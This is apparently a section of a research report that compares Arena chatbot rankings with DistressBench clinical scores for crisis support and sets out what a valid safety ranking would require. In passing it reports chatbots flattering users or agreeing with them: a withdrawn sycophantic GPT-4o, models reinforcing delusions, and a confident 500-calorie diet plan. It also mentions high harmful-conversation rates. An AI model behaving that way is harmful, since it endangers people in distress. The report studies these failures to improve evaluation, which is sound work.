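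## Whether a high ranking predicts safe help for people in distress

Arenas and clinician-designed tests often score the same models, so readers can check whether the models that win votes also respond well in a crisis. The paper on DistressBench doesn't compare its scores with Arena's ranks. The correlations in this section are this report's own calculations from the published figures.

### Eight models on two lists

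On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models from 9.2 million votes, under the heading "Which model is the best at everyday chat?" Its overview lists the names and ranks of the top 15 models and of models without cost data. Eight of the 25 models in DistressBench appear in that overview under a matching name. The comparison leaves out models that Arena lists in several versions, such as DeepSeek's.

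| Model | Arena rank | DistressBench score | Order on Arena | Order on DistressBench | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 69.4% | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 71.6% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 12 | 84.9% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 15 | 88.4% | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| GLM-5 | 73 | 71.2% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 130 | 80.6% | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 227 | 63.7% | 7 | 7 | 0 |
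| Llama 4 Maverick | 260 | 41.2% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. If *d* is the difference between a model's two places and *n* is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 48) / (8 × 63) = 0.43

About one in seven random orderings would give a correlation of 0.43 or more. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.9. This interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the models as independent, although Meta made four of them and Anthropic made two.

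The versions may also differ in ways you can't tell from their names. Arena's entries for the Claude and Muse Spark models specify high or maximum reasoning effort, while Rein and colleagues used their own settings and a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

The top four models in the table are within 11 points of one another on Arena, so the highest has about a 52% chance of beating the lowest. Differences this small are hard to tell from noise. In a separate table, Arena gives its top ten entries margins of error of 3 to 10 points, and the entry in tenth place could belong anywhere from 4th to 21st. On DistressBench, the model that Arena ranks lowest of the four in the first table does better than the one it ranks highest, by 19 percentage points.

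The March 2026 SEAL Showdown list from Scale shares only one model with DistressBench. That model, Llama 4 Maverick, was joint last.

### Newer models and better scores

The correlation depends heavily on which models it includes.

| Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All eight | 0.43 |
| All eight, counting only replies that weren't blank | 0.55 |
| Without Llama 4 Maverick | 0.14 |
| Without Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b | −0.37 |

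The second row excludes Claude's final replies that a filter left blank. Claude Fable 5 scored 75.3% on the remaining replies, which would move it from 16th to 7th among the 25 models. Which figure is fairer depends on whether people using the product would encounter the same filter.

The last two rows show that the positive correlation comes from two models released in 2025, which do poorly on both lists. Among the other six, the more popular models tended to score slightly worse, but six models are far too few to establish a trend.

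Arena scores and clinical scores can correlate across models of different ages even when arena scores don't help identify the safer of two models of the same age. Suppose two 2025 models have arena scores of 1,300 and 1,320, and clinical scores of 50% and 45%. Two 2026 models have arena scores of 1,480 and 1,500, and clinical scores of 75% and 70%. The rank correlation across all four is 0.6 because the newer pair scores higher on both measures, but within each pair, the model that voters prefer is less safe. People usually choose among current models, so the correlation within a generation matters more to them than the correlation across several years.

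A second list allows a rough test within one generation of models. In July 2026, the bank MUFG's newsletter, *AI Weekly* (2026), printed the top of Arena's ranking, which included six models from DistressBench.

| Model | Arena rank, July 2026 | DistressBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 68.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 71.4% |
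| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17 | 66.9% |

Here the correlation is 0.09, with an interval from about −0.8 to 0.8. The six clinical scores are also close together, so their order is partly due to chance. The list is second-hand and may not be exact. Arena added GPT-5.6 Sol to the text leaderboard only on 31 July, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

A newer version of a model doesn't always respond better to people in distress. Muse Spark 1.3 ranks three places above Muse Spark 1.2 on Arena but scored 3.5 percentage points lower on DistressBench. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall, but only because it left fewer replies blank. Rein and colleagues found that the newer version scored 2.3 points lower on the 668 conversations that both versions answered.

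Muse Glimmer is the clearest mismatch on the November list, ranking 130th with Arena's voters but third on DistressBench. It has 30 billion parameters, which is small for a leading model. Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) stress that reliable responses to a crisis depend on alignment and safety engineering as well as a model's scale or openness. If so, a developer could make a modest model good at this task without improving the coding or general knowledge that wins most battles.

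### How a strong correlation can hide a dangerous model

A larger comparison might find a much stronger correlation, but that wouldn't make the top-ranked model safe. Imagine that an arena and a clinical test put *n* models in the same order, except that the most popular model is the most dangerous. That model is *n* − 1 places out of position and each of the others is one place out. The squared differences add up to

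(*n* − 1)² + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)

and Spearman's formula then simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6 / (*n* + 1)

| Number of models | Correlation when the top model is the most dangerous |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.33 |
| 25 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 427, as on Arena | 0.99 |

On a list as long as Arena's, the correlation between rank and safety could be almost perfect even if the top-ranked model were the least safe. The correlation also gives every model equal weight, however many people use it. A dangerous model in first place would probably reach far more people than one in 300th place, partly because of its rank.

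### Grok, GPT-4o, Gemini and Maverick

Grok 4.3 had far more harmful conversations than the other general assistants in MIRROR-Eval, the 20-turn test of consumer products. The model joined Arena's text leaderboard on 1 May 2026 and was outside the top 18 in the list MUFG printed in July.

| Assistant | Arena rank, July 2026 | Conversations with five or more harmful labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 36% |
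| GPT-5.5 | 14 and 16 (two settings) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Below 18 | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | Below 18 | 83% |

The highest-ranked of the four assistants was the second most harmful. A person who considered only the top 18 models would have ruled out both the safest of the four and the most harmful, Grok. Arena voters had not put Grok at the top, so this case doesn't show that popularity leads people to the most dangerous product. The products may also behave differently from the versions in the arena.

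GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro belong to an earlier generation of models, which were more likely than current ones to reinforce delusions in Transluce's tests. In November 2026, Arena ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro 95th and the March 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o 101st. Dozens of newer models have entered above them, so these ranks don't show where they stood when they were new. Of the models named above ChatGPT-4o in the overview, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 came out before May 2025. The overview doesn't name the models in about sixty of the higher places, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably among the favourites of their generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro still shared third place on SEAL Showdown as late as March 2026.

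The sycophantic version of ChatGPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew came out a month after the March version. None of the GPT-4o entries in the overview has its date, so the leaderboard can't show how arena voters would have judged it, although people who tried it inside ChatGPT seemed to like it.

The public version of Llama 4 Maverick is last among the eight models on both lists, so popularity appears to predict safety well in its case. However, people who chose Maverick in April 2025 because of the customised version's high rank got this public version. Rein and colleagues found that it met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising distress, so it often failed to detect that the user was in crisis. They did not test the customised version, which may have done better or worse.

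### Clinicians, people in distress and other judges

When votes and clinical scores disagree, the voters aren't necessarily wrong. Clinicians also disagree with one another, and people in distress may want something that neither voters nor clinicians reward.

The clinicians who rated replies for Rein and colleagues barely agreed on which ones were safe or fit to send, but their judgements were somewhat related to the checklist scores. When a clinician would send one reply but not another, they had marked the first as meeting more of the criteria about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Replies that a clinician called safe met 63.5% of the criteria on average, while those called unsafe met 47.5%. But the same clinician marked the criteria and judged the reply, which may have made the two seem more closely related than they were.

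An arena with clinicians as voters would face this difficulty if it asked them only which reply was better. Choosing between two replies may be easier than judging one on its own, and pooling many votes would average out random disagreement. But pooling would not resolve a disagreement of principle, such as whether to recommend a crisis line to someone who is sad but in no immediate danger.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used AI for emotional support. To decide what to ask, they first searched 3.3 million posts in 33 Reddit communities and found about 2,000 that seemed to discuss both AI and severe distress. Two researchers, one trained in clinical psychology and one in computer science, read 100 of these closely and listed the recurring reasons and experiences. They then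 used the survey to test whether these patterns held in a wider group.

Most participants were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people, rather than being unable to get treatment. They ranked honesty above warmth. Participants in every group reported benefits, but those who had thought about suicide in the past year described more replies that facilitated harm and more reliance on AI than those who had not.

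The ranking of honesty above warmth suggests that people in distress and clinicians want some of the same things. It is also evidence against the worry that such people simply want comfort. But this was a stated preference, and when people chose among three chatbots in the earlier experiment, most chose the one that took their side. Someone who sincerely asks for honesty in a survey may still prefer reassurance in a moment of distress.

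Users and clinicians seem to disagree about crisis help. The more serious the participants' condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate to crisis services. In an arena, the people at greatest risk might therefore vote against replies that earn points on DistressBench for giving a crisis number. Replacing ordinary voters with people in distress would make the votes more relevant, but not necessarily a better guide to safety.

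The conflict also doesn't show that these users misjudge their own needs. Varadarajan and colleagues describe a tension between respecting a person's choices and intervening to protect them. Someone who already has a therapist may gain little from advice to find one. Someone who feels like a burden may ignore a suggestion to call a friend, even though many checklists would count that suggestion as help. Psychologists link the belief that others would be better off without you to the desire for suicide, so a better reply might address that belief before suggesting whom to call. A clinician and a user could both prefer that reply to one that gives only a phone number.

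Language models are a third kind of judge, and their reliability depends on the task. Varadarajan and colleagues cite research in which models rated replies to suicidal people, sometimes more accurately than trained clinicians, and other research in which models did worse than clinicians at responding safely to delusions. Models answering questions about suicide agreed with experts when the risk was very high or very low but diverged from them when it was intermediate. An operator would probably most want an independent judge for those intermediate cases.

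### Traits that win votes and traits that help

Some chatbot behaviors that win votes would also help a person in distress, but others could endanger them. The table compares patterns in general arena votes with what good crisis support seems to require.

| Trait of the reply | In arena votes | For someone in distress |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | Tends to win | Leaves room for practical steps, but may be too much to read |
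| Agreement | Tends to win | Comforting about feelings, dangerous about a delusion or hopelessness |
| Confidence | Tends to win | Can steady a person in an emergency or strengthen a false belief |
| Empathy | Makes little difference | Necessary, though most models already show it |
| A question at the end | Tends to lose | Can establish whether the person is safe |
| Stated limits | Tends to lose | Makes clear that the chatbot can't replace a clinician |
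| Refusal | Usually loses | Right for a request about methods, but not enough alone |

Detail is the trait on which voters and clinicians agree most. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to sound kinder and cover more steps, but they were no better at avoiding harm. The correlation between a reply's length and its score was 0.40 for compassion, 0.27 for de-escalation, 0.19 for crisis resources and −0.04 for avoiding harm.

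When a user asks for help with a dangerous goal, several of the features that win votes can make a reply more harmful. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to plan a diet of 500 calories a day. A confident, well-organised meal plan does what the user asked and has most of these features. A safer reply might decline to write the plan, ask how the person has been eating and suggest seeing a doctor. Axios reports that models are getting better at handling obvious crises, but that it is harder to stop them from agreeing with a user whose goal is dangerous.

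However, any one trait has little effect on an arena score. Arena's records suggest that a reply which ends with a question wins about 43% of the time against one that doesn't. If a model ended its replies this way only for users in distress, and they accounted for 1% of its battles, the habit would lower its score by about half a point. A developer would have almost no reason to remove it to improve the model's ranking. The risk is that a developer trains a model to ask fewer questions everywhere, because people who want code or recipes find them annoying, and the model then asks fewer in a crisis too.

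A model can have a habit that voters seem to dislike and still rank well. In DistressBench, Muse Spark 1.2 usually said that it isn't a clinician, which the median model rarely did, yet it ranked 15th on Arena in November. It may give such warnings mainly to people in distress, so few Arena voters would see them. All the vote patterns in the table come from general prompts.

### What a valid ranking would need

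A ranking meant to guide people in distress would have to be based on conversations about distress. Varadarajan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Explicit messages would not be enough, because "most people don't say 'I'm at risk' directly," as Grin Lord, the chief executive of the company Mpathic, told Axios. The ranking would also have to cover ordinary-looking requests, such as those for diets or farewell letters, and conversations with people who already have a therapist or who feel like a burden.

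Clinicians should judge these conversations against specific criteria, since they agree much better on those than on whether a reply is good overall. People who have been through a crisis should help write the criteria and should rate the replies separately. An operator could then publish both sets of ratings, so that a reply doesn't look like a success if clinicians approve of it but users would ignore it. DistressBench keeps half of its conversations private so that its makers can detect models that have trained on the public half. Any popular clinical ranking would need a similar precaution.

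The judges would also need to see whole conversations. Arena has taken a step towards this. Since May 2026, its leaderboards, which otherwise exclude direct chats, have included votes from some that the site turns into battles partway through. These votes follow earlier exchanges, but Arena found two new biases in them. People favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena now corrects for both. A long conversation about distress might similarly lead people to favour a familiar model, even if it had been reinforcing a delusion.

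Votes from these converted chats record only which of the two replies the user preferred. If both replies are dangerous, the user can skip the vote, but Arena then discards the comparison. A safety ranking would have to keep these cases because they matter most.

Arena's ranking of AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, includes a steerability score that used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena began to score every turn it could judge. A test of crisis support could make the same error by rewarding a chatbot for backing down after endorsing a delusion but giving no credit to one that never endorsed it.

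Later outcomes are the hardest to measure. According to Varadarajan and colleagues, no clinically grounded evaluation of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict safety or outcomes among high-risk users. Trials of specialised mental-health chatbots have reported fewer symptoms in people with mild to moderate problems, but these trials tend to exclude people in acute danger. A follow-up study could record whether people harmed themselves or sought care. It could also record whether they later confided in anyone, because so many users turn to AI to avoid burdening others.

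Finally, a ranking would need a minimum safety standard that votes won on other tasks, such as coding or travel planning, could not offset. Suppose model A meets 90% of a clinical checklist but gives a dangerous reply in 2% of conversations, while model B meets 85% and gives a dangerous reply in 0.2%. A ranking by checklist score would put A first. A rule allowing dangerous replies in at most 0.5% of conversations would exclude A and keep B.

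Enforcing such a rule requires a large test. If a model gives no dangerous replies in *n* independent conversations, its true rate of dangerous replies could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. A perfect record on the 718 DistressBench conversations would therefore rule out only rates above about 0.4%. If 0.15% of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 had conversations about suicide, a 0.4% failure rate would affect about 3,000 of those 750,000 people a week, even if each had only one such conversation.

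The standard would also have to apply to each kind of crisis separately. On average, models scored 75.1% on DistressBench conversations about self-worth but 62.8% on those about self-injury without suicidal intent. The test has only 20 conversations of the second kind, so a model could handle all of them safely and still have a true failure rate of up to 14%.

Clinicians would have to check the apparent failures before excluding a model. In DistressBench, clinicians gave the same verdict on 84.4% of the criteria about harmful content, so they could disagree about whether a model exceeds a limit of 0.5%. If they confirmed four dangerous replies from model B in 2,000 conversations, its true rate would probably be below 0.46%, and it would pass. Model A would have produced about 40 dangerous replies in the same number of conversations.
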